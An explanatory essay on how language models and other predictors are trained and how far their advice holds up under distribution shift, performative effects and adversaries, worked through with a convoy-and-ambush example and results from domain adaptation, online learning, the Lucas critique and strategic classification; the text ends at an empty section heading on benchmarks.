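# Predictive Text Models as Decision Support in Changing and Adversarial Environments

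## Text predictors, decision support and changing environments

A language model is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Most people encounter language models as chatbots. Companies, governments and armed forces also use them for decision support, meaning output that a person uses to make a decision, such as a summary of incoming reports, a forecast or a suggested plan. The model learned from text written in the past, and conditions may have changed since then, sometimes because a competitor or an enemy changed them on purpose. People disagree about how far anyone can rely on the model's advice in that situation, and the disagreement starts with how these models are made.

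### How developers make a language model

The process begins with pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) until the model gives high probability to the token that in fact came next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as

J(θ) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

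Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and P is the probability the model gave to token xₜ based on all the tokens before it. A confident wrong guess is penalized heavily because it gives the actual token a tiny probability, whose logarithm is a large negative number. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. A model does well by matching what people wrote, though doing so across enough subjects requires learning grammar, facts and a good deal about how situations usually unfold. *RLP* (2025) traces next-token prediction to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and describes it as still the dominant pretraining objective.

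After pretraining, a language model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how people rank the model's outputs, a separate reward model learns from the rankings, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model to receive higher rewards.

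Newer systems also learn from tasks with checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes this method, in which a fixed rule compares the output with a reference answer, from human feedback, which relies on a learned model of human preferences. The objective becomes E[r(o, a)], the average reward r over many questions, where o is the model's response and a is the known correct answer. The reward no longer depends on what a person would have written next, so a chain of reasoning that nobody has written down earns full reward if its answer is correct.

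"Predictive text" describes pretraining well but a finished system only partly. Prediction still makes up most of the training by volume. The openly documented model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on selected material such as mathematics and code for another 100 billion, less than 2 percent as many. But the later stages change what a model can do. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) measured the effect of 500 billion midtraining tokens on one model, holding the later fine-tuning constant. Scores rose by 3.8, 7.0 and 3.5 points on three versions of SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

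Even pretraining data no longer consists only of human writing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a version of the model trained for reasoning, but without examples of tool use, did much worse than a rival model on most tests of acting through software. Adding such examples during pretraining closed much of the gap. Some of the examples came from synthetic environments and some from the model's own earlier training runs, so they record trial and error by machines.

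Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as the cutoff for the model, which was released on 1 September 2026, and says Anthropic will not retire it before September 2027. By then, the model's built-in knowledge will be more than a year old. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that its models may lack accurate information about anything after their cutoffs.

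Developers work around the cutoff with retrieval, in which software fetches current documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that assembles the input, calls tools such as web search, and feeds the results back to the model in a loop until the task is done. The paper also notes that more of the learning now happens during use, through in-context adaptation, in which a model adjusts to new information in its input while its parameters stay the same.

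### Summarising, forecasting and recommending

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, reviewed military decision-support products, most of them American, and sorted their tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. They observed that vendors often offer all three in a single tool. In civilian terms, the tasks are summarising what is known, recommending what to do, and forecasting what will happen. These tasks depend on the past in quite different ways, as a car navigation example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) shows.

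Suppose a crash has partly blocked the main road as thousands of people drive home from a concert. A driver reads in a system's summary of traffic reports that the main road is half closed and the country road is clear. The system relies on past data only to interpret the reports, so "lane closed" must still mean what it meant last year. If the reports are current and correct, the summary can be right even if the night is unlike any before it.

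A forecast that the country road will take twenty minutes depends on accurate traffic reports and on the relation between the number of cars and the travel time being the same tonight as on the nights in the data. A recommendation to take that road must also account for what the driver wants (the shortest expected trip, or the smallest chance of missing a flight) and what will happen once people act on the advice. If the system sends everyone down the country road, the road will jam, and the advice will be bad even though the reports were accurate and the forecast was sound when the system made it.

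The point about what the driver wants has a parallel in economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that as machine learning makes prediction cheaper, good data and clear judgment about aims become more valuable, because prediction has to be combined with them. Both may be scarce in war.

Summarising seems to be the safest of the jobs, and there is modest evidence for this. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot to condense a handbook and a mission report, and it did well. They concluded that summarising and generating text suit military use most directly. However, their trial was informal, the model's data ended in October 2023, and its suggestions changed when they repeated a conversation on another day.

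Wording alone can turn a summary into a forecast. Probasco and colleagues compare a display that gives a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that shows unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. The second leaves the reader to ask whether the current case is comparable to the past ones.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Let x be the input, such as a patient's symptoms, and y the thing to predict, such as the disease. Let p be the probabilities in the training data and q the probabilities in the data the model is used on. The joint probability p(x, y) can be written as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor in one of these products changes while the other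 stays fixed.

- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). A classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons, an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter.
- Label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). During an outbreak more patients have pneumonia, but the disease shows itself in the same way, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) points out.
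- Concept shift: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while q(x) = p(x). The same article is local news for one newspaper and world news for another, in the example of *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

These kinds of shift differ in how easily they can be corrected. The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), so that inputs more common in the new setting than in the old one count for more. A developer can estimate this ratio without knowing any outcomes, by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The remedy fails for inputs that occur in the new setting but had zero probability in the old one, because their weight would be infinite and the training data contains no such examples to reweight.

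Label shift allows a similar correction, provided that the classifier was reasonably accurate to begin with and no new categories have appeared. Concept shift is much harder to correct. Dive into Deep Learning gives the limiting case, in which the distribution of inputs stays exactly the same but every label flips. Detecting that change requires seeing outcomes, because no number of inputs would reveal it. Concept shift is the dangerous kind for decision-makers, since troop movements that meant an exercise for ten years can mean an invasion in the eleventh even when the satellite pictures look the same.

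Real upheavals rarely fit into just one of these categories. Probasco and colleagues note that models for shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, as the pandemic changed people's habits. The new habits plausibly altered both the mix of inputs and how inputs related to outcomes.

### Environments that drift, react or resist

The formulas describe how old and new data differ, but not why. The cause matters because it determines whether the environment will keep changing while someone corrects the model.

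Researchers call an environment non-stationary when its statistical patterns change over time, whatever the model does. For example, a shop's recommendation system trained in December will keep recommending Santa hats in January. If the change is slow, regular updates with new data can keep the model current.

Other environments change in response to predictions about them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this effect, called performative prediction, with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that will appear once someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Deployment thus changes the data the model faces, and retraining on the new data may change the data again. A prediction can make itself more or less likely to come true. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge that customer more interest, which makes default more likely, whereas *Performative Prediction*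 (2023) notes that traffic predictions can defeat themselves. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought the problem fatal to economic forecasting because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Later theorists showed that under certain conditions a forecast can equal the outcome it causes. These effects can occur even when nobody is trying to make the forecast fail.

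An opponent wants the prediction to fail, or at least profits when it does. Spammers, for example, study what a filter catches and write messages unlike anything in its training data. Kehrenberg and colleagues show that this adversarial adaptation is mathematically a case of performative prediction. In practice, though, a track record is much less reliable against an opponent. When an environment drifts slowly, last month's error rate is a fair guide to this month's, but an opponent can let a system succeed for a year and save the deception for when the stakes are highest. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* argues that a source of strength in war attracts the other side's attention. An AI system that improved an army's decisions would therefore give the enemy a reason to target it.

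### The sceptical argument and its replies

Together, these points make a case against relying on language models for serious decisions. Different writers defend different parts of it, but the full argument is roughly as follows.

1. What a language model has learned comes from records older than its training cutoff.
2. The situations in which people most need advice differ from those records.
3. Where there is an opponent, the opponent chooses the difference, and chooses one that hurts.
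4. A system that generalises from past records gives poor advice where the present departs from them.

Therefore the advice fails when it matters most.

Few people would contest the premise about opponents, and most of the disagreement concerns premise 4. Felin and Sako defend it in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, calling AI "necessarily always backward-looking". They cite puzzles on which language models failed, such as continuing a letter sequence in a scrambled alphabet or working out how many sisters Alice's brother has. Those results come from models of 2024 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Felin and Sako also cite research on venture capital, where investors who rely on data-driven tools lean towards start-ups that resemble past ones and are less likely to achieve major success. That finding concerns real investments and should date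 less quickly, but it covers machine learning and predictive analytics in general and does not isolate language models.

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that command in war requires abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. They argue that machine learning performs induction, generalising from past cases, and that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* extends the claim to generative AI, and Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also doubts that such systems can handle the novel situations that arise in the fog of war. If Hunter and Bowen are right, waiting for better models is pointless. But their conclusion depends on the assumption that a system built by statistical learning can only perform induction,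 which their opponents deny.

One reply is that models adapt to new input. Premise 1 holds for much of what is stored in a model's parameters, but not for retrieved documents, which may include reports from this morning. Retrieval therefore greatly reduces ignorance of recent events. It helps less with concept shift, because new reports may look entirely normal even though their meaning has changed, and it does not by itself protect against an opponent who writes some of the documents.

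Another reply is that models both recall and reason. Training on checkable answers rewards any reasoning that reaches the right answer, familiar or not, and *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) credits this training with strong gains in reasoning, primarily in mathematics and code. This answers the puzzles well. It is much less clear whether the skill carries over to a negotiation or a battle, because no one can check answers about a war that has not happened.

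Defenders can also point out that human experts learn from the past too, as generals do from old campaigns and doctors from previous patients. Felin and Sako acknowledge that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues believe mechanical prediction beats human judgment, but they answer that people can disbelieve the data and run an experiment to produce new data. Their example is Airbnb, whose founders continued when experts saw no sign that travellers would stay in strangers' homes. We can learn little from a success chosen in hindsight about how often people who defy the evidence are right. Experimenting is also not obviously unique to humans, since the agents that van Duijn and colleagues describe take actions, observe the effects and adjust.

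A fair comparison therefore sets a model against the person who would otherwise decide, with the same information and in the same changed circumstances. Some failures would count against neither. Probasco and colleagues liken predicting where an enemy will move next to guessing an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors, where some uncertainty remains no matter how much data anyone collects.

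## What theory proves about environments that drift or respond

In rock, paper, scissors, a player who picks each option at random with equal probability gives the opponent no pattern to exploit. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have proved similar guarantees for many settings where the future differs from the past, and have shown that some other guarantees are impossible. The results differ mainly in what they assume about why the environment changes. A small military example makes them easier to compare.

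### Two roads and one ambush

Each day a supply convoy takes road A or road B, and an opponent lays one ambush. If the convoy meets the ambush, it suffers a loss 50 percent of the time on A and 80 percent on B, where the ambushers have better cover.

| Chance of a loss | Ambush on A | Ambush on B |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes A | 50% | 0% |
| Convoy takes B | 0% | 80% |

So far the opponent has placed the ambush on A 20 percent of the time. A convoy that always took A would have suffered losses on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of days, and one that always took B on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent. A model fitted to this history therefore recommends A and forecasts losses on 10 percent of days. The forecast is correct until the opponent notices that every convoy takes A and starts placing the ambush there every day, which raises losses to 50 percent of days.

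Suppose instead that the convoy draws lots each morning and takes A with probability p. An ambush on A then causes an expected loss of 0.5p, and an ambush on B causes 0.8(1 − p). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving 0.5p = 0.8(1 − p) gives p = 0.8/1.3 = 8/13, and the expected loss is 4/13, about 31 percent, whatever the opponent does. The opponent can even know the probabilities, as long as the day's draw stays secret. No plan can guarantee a smaller expected loss, because an opponent who also ambushes A with probability 8/13 inflicts an expected loss of 4/13 whichever road the convoy takes.

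This protection raises the convoy's losses against the opponent's old habits from 10 percent to 31 percent. The mix also relies on past data, because the figures of 50 and 80 percent come from records. If ambushes on A had become 70 percent effective without anyone noticing, the same mix could lose 0.7 × 8/13, or 43 percent.

### The domain-adaptation bound

The best-known result about moving a model from one environment to another concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into two categories. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the old environment the source, S, and the new one the target, T. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a chosen class H satisfies

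ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

- ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate in the new environment, which is what the user wants to know.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate in the old environment, which the developer can measure.
- d̂ measures how different the inputs look. For any two classifiers in H, take how often they disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. Half of d̂ is the largest gap between these rates that any pair produces in the samples.
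- The square-root term allows for estimating that gap from samples, with m′ unlabelled inputs from each environment. The number d is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many different patterns its classifiers can fit.
- λ is the smallest combined error, old plus new, that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares h with the ideal classifier, the one that achieves λ. If both do well in the old environment, they must mostly agree there. If the inputs in the two environments look similar, the classifiers must mostly agree in the new environment too. So h can be much worse than the ideal classifier only where the inputs differ.

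Developers can estimate every term on the right except λ without any outcomes from the new environment. Computing λ requires those outcomes because it includes an error rate in the new environment. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases they care about, such as adapting a spam filter to a new user, since people broadly agree on what spam is.

The two-road example shows what happens when λ is large. Suppose the task is to predict where the ambush is from morning reports that contain no clue, so the only available classifiers are "always A" and "always B". On the old data, "always B" is wrong 20 percent of the time. The opponent then switches to A for good, but the reports look the same as before, so d̂ is zero. The combined error on the old and new data is 0.8 + 0 for "always A" and 0.2 + 1 for "always B", so λ, the smaller total, is 0.8. With plenty of data the sampling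 term vanishes, and the bound for "always B" is 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 1, which matches its actual error because it is now wrong every time. An analyst who looked only at the measurable terms would have seen an error of 0.2 and no sign of change.

The bound is also too loose to give useful numerical estimates for large neural networks. With 10,000 inputs from each environment, δ = 0.05 and a VC dimension of only 10, the sampling term alone is about 0.57. With a VC dimension of a billion, getting that term below 1 would take roughly 900 billion inputs from each environment. The inequality is more useful for understanding what must be true for old performance to carry over.

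A little labelled data from the new environment helps a great deal. Ben-David and colleagues also study training with weight α on errors on new examples and 1 − α on errors on old ones. The weighted error then differs from the true error in the new environment by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), where d now stands for the true difference between the old and new inputs. A high α lowers this bound but makes the result depend on a few new examples, which may be unrepresentative. On product-review sentiment, intermediate weights chosen to balance these two effects did better than using only old data, only new data or equal weights.

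### Variables the text does not record

Developers who cannot get outcomes for new inputs often reweight old examples to resemble those inputs. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) show in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* why this can fail for language models even when done correctly. The weights can use only what the model represents numerically, so they leave out facts outside the text, such as what its writer intended, and details in the text that a human reader would see but the model's representation has lost.

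The resulting error in the estimate of the model's performance is at most ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν. Two of these factors can be computed from data. σ measures how poorly the representation predicts the model's loss, and ν grows as the old and new inputs overlap less. The other three describe the missing variables. C_Y is how much they would help to predict the loss, C_D is how much they would help to tell the new environment from the old, and ρ is how strongly those two contributions are correlated. Analysts can't compute these three from the old data, which lacks the missing variables, so they have to choose plausible values, for example by hiding a known variable and measuring how much difference it makes.

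Lin and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model now well behind the frontier, with competition mathematics problems it had probably seen in training. The new environment consisted of two altered versions of these problems, one that changed only surface details such as the numbers and one that changed the logic of the solution. The standard correction overestimated the model's performance on both, and by more where the logic had changed. Later models would score differently, but the inequality holds for any model.

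In other experiments, they trained simple models to do well under the worst case the inequality allows. Performance improved with the assumed strength of the missing variables up to a point, then fell. The best value of the product ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 for predicting how readers rate the emotion in a sentence and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a different site. No one could have determined the right amount of caution for either task from the training data.

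In the example of the two roads, the missing variable is whether the opponent has noticed the pattern. The theorem, like reweighting in general, also fails for situations that had no chance of occurring in the old environment, such as a deception that nobody has tried before. In those situations, results can be worse than the theorem's worst case.

### Learning from feedback, day by day

These results concern a model that someone trains once and then moves. A system that sees outcomes as it goes can have much stronger guarantees. In the standard version of the problem, a decision-maker has K advisers, called experts, and each day divides its trust among them before seeing how each one did. Regret is the decision-maker's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight:

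R_T = Σₜ Σₖ pₜ(k) ℓₜ(k) − minₖ Σₜ ℓₜ(k)

Here pₜ(k) is the share of trust in expert k on day t, and ℓₜ(k), between 0 and 1, is that expert's loss. The Hedge algorithm starts with equal shares. After each day it multiplies expert k's share by e^(−ηℓₜ(k)), where η sets how fast it reacts, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the guarantee that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved: with η = √(8 ln K / T),

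R_T ≤ √((T/2) ln K)

The bound holds however the losses arise. Regret grows more slowly than the number of days, so average regret per day shrinks towards zero. A simpler proof in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound twice as large, but makes the trade-off in choosing η easier to see. It bounds regret by (ln K)/η + ηT/2. A small η makes the first term large because the algorithm takes too long to drop bad experts, and a large η makes the second term large because the algorithm overreacts to individual days.

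For the convoy, the two experts are "take A" and "take B". Over 100 days the regret is at most √(50 × 0.693), or about 5.9 losses. However the opponent divides its ambushes, at least one of the roads would have had expected losses of at most 4/13 a day. So Hedge loses at most 31 + 6 = 37 percent over 100 days, and at most about 33 percent over 1,000 days, without knowing anything about the opponent's habits in advance. It must learn every evening where the ambush was, even when the convoy took the other road.

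The experts could be ten language models. An organisation that weighted them by results would do nearly as well as the best of the ten, which helps little if all ten are bad. The theorem covers the rule for updating the weights, not the models themselves. A language model with fixed parameters can adjust its predictions to outcomes only if someone feeds those outcomes back to it, and no theorem guarantees that it will use them as well as Hedge does.

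A fixed expert can also be a weak standard. If the ambush is on B for 50 days and on A for the next 50, the best fixed choice, always taking A, loses 25 convoys, while a planner who foresaw the switch would lose none.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, use the planner with perfect foresight as the standard. They limit how much the environment can change by a variation budget V_T, which adds up, over T periods, the largest change in the cost of any action from one period to the next. The smallest regret anyone can guarantee is then of order

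V_T^α · T^(1−α)

with α equal to 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the shape of the costs and the kind of feedback. In an unchanging environment with convex costs and noisy information about their slope, the order is √T. With change, it becomes V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Divided by T, that is (V_T/T)^(1/3) per period, so eight times as much change over the same period doubles the guaranteed loss per period.

If V_T grows in proportion to T, no method can guarantee that average regret falls to zero. Each time the ambush moves from one road to the other, the loss from taking B changes by 0.8. A single move adds 0.8 to V_T however long the season is, and a good method recovers from it. An opponent who moves the ambush every few days makes V_T grow at a steady rate, and the convoy's average loss stays above a clairvoyant's.

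Besbes and colleagues also show that an algorithm designed for the fixed-expert problem can reach the best possible rates if it is restarted at intervals, discarding what it has learned. The right interval depends on how fast the environment changes, because frequent restarts waste data and rare ones leave the algorithm relying on stale data. The guarantee weakens if the planner misjudges the speed of change.

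### The Lucas critique

Nothing so far requires the change to be a response to the advice. Economists met that problem decades ago. In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the practice of fitting equations to past data and then simulating new government policies with them. Such a simulation treats the economy as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy, ε random shocks, and θ a set of numbers estimated from history. It holds θ fixed while varying x. But θ summarises how people decide what to buy, invest and charge, and they decide partly by what they expect the government to do. If λ now stands for the policy rule, θ should be θ(λ), which changes when the rule does.

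His example was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. Some economists read it as a menu from which governments could choose. Lucas imagined sellers who see the price of their own product rise but cannot tell whether demand for it has risen or all prices have. They guess that it is partly each and produce more. If average inflation is π, output follows

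yₜ = b(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) − bπ + trend

where p is the (logarithm of the) general price level and b measures how strongly sellers respond. While π stays constant, the data show a stable link between inflation and output. A government that raises inflation permanently raises pₜ − pₜ₋₁ and π by the same amount, once sellers have understood the new policy. The terms cancel and output does not rise at all. More erratic prices would also shrink b, since sellers would learn to treat price changes as noise.

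The errors can be large. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit that firms expect to be temporary, and so hurry to use, could have about seven times the effect of one they think is permanent. He accepted that the same models forecast well in the short term, especially when forecasters kept adjusting them, but argued that this success is no evidence that the models can compare policies. Similarly, the convoy model's 10 percent forecast was accurate for a world in which nobody acted on its advice, but that accuracy is no evidence that the model can predict what happens when someone does.

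Lucas thought that responses become predictable when the government adopts clear rules and explains them to the public. An army would rarely want to explain its rules to the enemy. The 8/13 mix is a partial exception, because the enemy gains no advantage from knowing it.

### Strategic classification

Lucas's households adapt to policy without trying to fool anyone, whereas *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who do try. It models a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects, and Contestant sees it and may alter the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people by their original inputs.

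Their example is a school that has noticed that children from homes with many books do well. Parents who learn this can buy extra books to get their children admitted. Suppose the school wants families who began with at least 100 books, each extra book costs 0.04 in these units, and families buy books only if the total cost is below 2. A published cutoff of 100 admits everyone who began with more than 50, because 49 books cost only 1.96. With a cutoff of 149, the school classifies every family correctly, because a family with 100 books buys 49 more, while a family with 99 would need 50, at a cost of 2, and buys none. However, some deserving families have to buy books solely to be admitted.

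Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently get close to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", meaning roughly that each state has its own cost, however one reaches it. With general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their classifier on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier with even a small amount of gaming, although they had deliberately used somewhat inaccurate costs for the spammers.

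The convoy is also safer when the opponent is reluctant to move the ambush. Suppose the opponent will keep the ambush away from its usual place on B only if doing so gains more than 0.3 successful ambushes a day. If the convoy takes A with probability p, moving the ambush gains the opponent 0.5p − 0.8(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.8 a day, which is at most 0.3 when p is at most 11/13. If the convoy sets p to 11/13, the ambush stays on B and succeeds on 0.8 × 2/13 of days, or about 12 percent, compared with the 31 percent limit that the convoy can guarantee without knowing the opponent's threshold. But if the planner has overestimated the threshold and the opponent moves to A, the ambush succeeds on 42 percent of days.

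### When repeated retraining settles down

Many organisations have no theory of how people will respond. They deploy a model, watch its accuracy fall, and retrain it on the newest data. In *Performative Prediction*, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues asked where this leads. With the distribution map D(θ) from the previous section and a loss ℓ, each retraining picks

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θₜ)} ℓ(z; θ)

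which is the model that would have done best on the data its predecessor produced. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. A performatively optimal model is one that has the lowest loss on the data it itself brings about.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε, the sensitivity of the environment, limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or data change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A change in the deployed model moves the data by at most ε times as much, which shifts the slope by at most β times that movement. Curvature of at least γ limits how far the minimum moves in response. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ.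 If that ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of these conditions fails.

Suppose a yes-or-no outcome starts at even odds, a certain feature raises the chance of "yes" by 0.2, and the prediction raises it further by a fifth of the effect the model predicts. Retraining produces estimates of 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25, where the prediction matches the outcome it helps to cause. The model at 0.25 is stable but not optimal. An estimate of 0.33 would give a slightly lower loss, because overstating the effect would make the outcomes more one-sided and easier to predict. The difference is small here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model is the worst one available.

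The convoy fails the condition because the opponent does not respond gradually. Once A looks like a better place to ambush than B, the whole ambush moves there. Retraining then never settles. The model recommends A, the ambush moves to A, the retrained model recommends B, and the ambush moves to B. If the opponent reacts promptly to each new model, losses alternate between 50 and 80 percent and average 65 percent. Regular updates, the natural remedy for slow drift, are therefore worse here than keeping the old model, which would have held losses at 50 percent.

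In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that just beyond the threshold, finding a stable model becomes as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists expect no efficient method for either problem in general. The difficulty remains even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model.

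The decision-maker can get around this by randomising, as the convoy did. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that if any no-regret algorithm, such as Hedge, produces T models in turn, then choosing among those models at random is stable to within Regret(T)/T. The theorem does not restrict how people respond, so it covers sudden jumps. Such jumps are common in practice. In Wisconsin schools, for example, students whose predicted chance of graduating fell just below a cutoff received extra help and became much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

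Suppose the convoy uses Hedge, tuned for 100 days, against an opponent who knows each day's probabilities and always chooses the more damaging road. The probability of taking A starts at 50 percent, reaches 64 percent on the fourth day and then stays between about 59 and 66 percent, close to the ideal 8/13. Losses stay close to 31 percent. Hedge gets close to the ideal mix without anyone solving the game. It still guarantees only stability, meaning that no fixed alternative would have done better on the data that appeared, although another policy might have produced better data.

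### Opponents who remember

That gap matters most when the opponent reacts to the player's past moves. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that ordinary regret is an odd measure in this setting, because it compares the player's loss with the loss from another action if the opponent had still reacted to the player's actual moves. The paper defines policy regret, which instead compares the player's loss with the loss if the player had followed another course from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. An algorithm can even achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad.

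No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory. Any algorithm chooses some action y on the first day with a probability p above zero. The opponent can impose no loss on the first day, then a loss of 1 every day afterward if the first action was y, and no loss otherwise. The player's expected loss over T days grows in proportion to pT, while someone who had always played a different action would have lost nothing. Ordinary regret is zero because, on any given day, every action incurs the same loss.

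In the convoy example, the first trip down one of the two roads might turn the villages along it against the army and give the opponent enough men to watch both roads permanently. A planner who does not know which road this is can do no better than choose at random, and half the time the first trip will lose the war, whatever the planner learns afterward.

If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, learning becomes possible again. The player repeats each action for a block of more than m rounds and learns from the block's average result, which mostly reflects the opponent's response to that action. An algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T then has policy regret of order T^(2/3), so learning is slower, but average regret per round still falls to zero. The method works only if the effects of mistakes fade, which is a reasonable assumption for switching costs or a price war but much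 less so for an invasion or the loss of an ally.

### What people did and what actions cause

A model can also go wrong when the opponent does nothing new, because it learned from people who had information it lacks. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box is opened contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

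Suppose an informant told the convoy's past commanders each morning where the ambush was, but the logs do not mention this. The commanders took A on the 80 percent of days when the ambush was on B, took B on the rest, and never lost a convoy. A model trained on the logs learns that convoys take A 80 percent of the time and that both roads are safe. If it imitates the commanders without the informant, choosing A at random on 80 percent of days, expected losses are 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 64, or about 21 percent.

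In symbols, the logs give the chance of outcome o after action a as Σ_s P(o | s, a) P(s | a), where s is the hidden situation. The factor P(s | a) is there because the commanders' choice revealed what they knew. A decision-maker without their knowledge needs

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_s P(o | s, a) P(s)

where do(a) means that someone sets the action from outside, so the choice carries no information about the situation. For road A this gives 0.2 × 50 = 10 percent, and for road B 64 percent, as at the start. Nobody can calculate these figures from the logs alone, since the logs contain no losses at all. It takes knowledge of where the ambushes were, or experience of convoys that set out without the informant.

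Ortega and colleagues show that a model avoids the delusion if it treats its own past outputs as interventions and only their results as evidence. Under broad conditions such a model comes to behave like the expert, but this requires knowledge of what causes what. The problem also disappears if the input contains what the expert knew. If a planner puts the informant's report into the prompt, for example, the formulas give the same answer.

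This argument applies most strongly to systems that learn only from records of human decisions. Training on tasks with checkable results gives language models some direct evidence about what actions cause, but little of that evidence concerns wars or diplomatic crises. For those, models still depend mostly on accounts of what people did, which often leave out the secret information those people acted on.

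### How much the worst case matters

Most of these guarantees hold against the worst environment that the assumptions allow, and the impossibility results need only one bad case, so neither shows how often such cases occur. Besbes and colleagues note that most real settings are less harsh than one that can change at any moment in the most damaging way. Strategic classification usually makes another unrealistic assumption, that people know the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops that assumption and has people estimate the classifier from examples, as a real opponent would have to.

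Which advice is better can depend on how long the campaign lasts and how much the opponent sees. Always taking A loses 10 percent until the opponent notices and 50 percent afterwards, while the safe mix loses 31 percent throughout. Always taking A is therefore better if the opponent needs more than about 48 percent of the campaign to notice. An opponent who has seen seven convoys, all on A, has good reason to move, since the mix would produce such a run only 3 percent of the time. An opponent who sees every convoy will have seen seven in a week, so always taking A is better only in a campaign of about two weeks or less. An opponent who sees one convoy in ten needs about ten weeks, so always taking A is better for almost five months. The comparison depends on how fast a particular opponent learns, which the theorems do not establish.

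## Benchmarks that test models on text written after training

The theorems do not establish how fast real environments change. Researchers can measure this for ordinary change, where nobody is trying to defeat the model. They test a model with a known training cutoff on material from successive months after the cutoff, and plot its score against the time since the cutoff. Some of that time passes before the model is released, about half a year for GPT-5.4 according to the dates in *HALLMARK* (2026).

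### How the tests work

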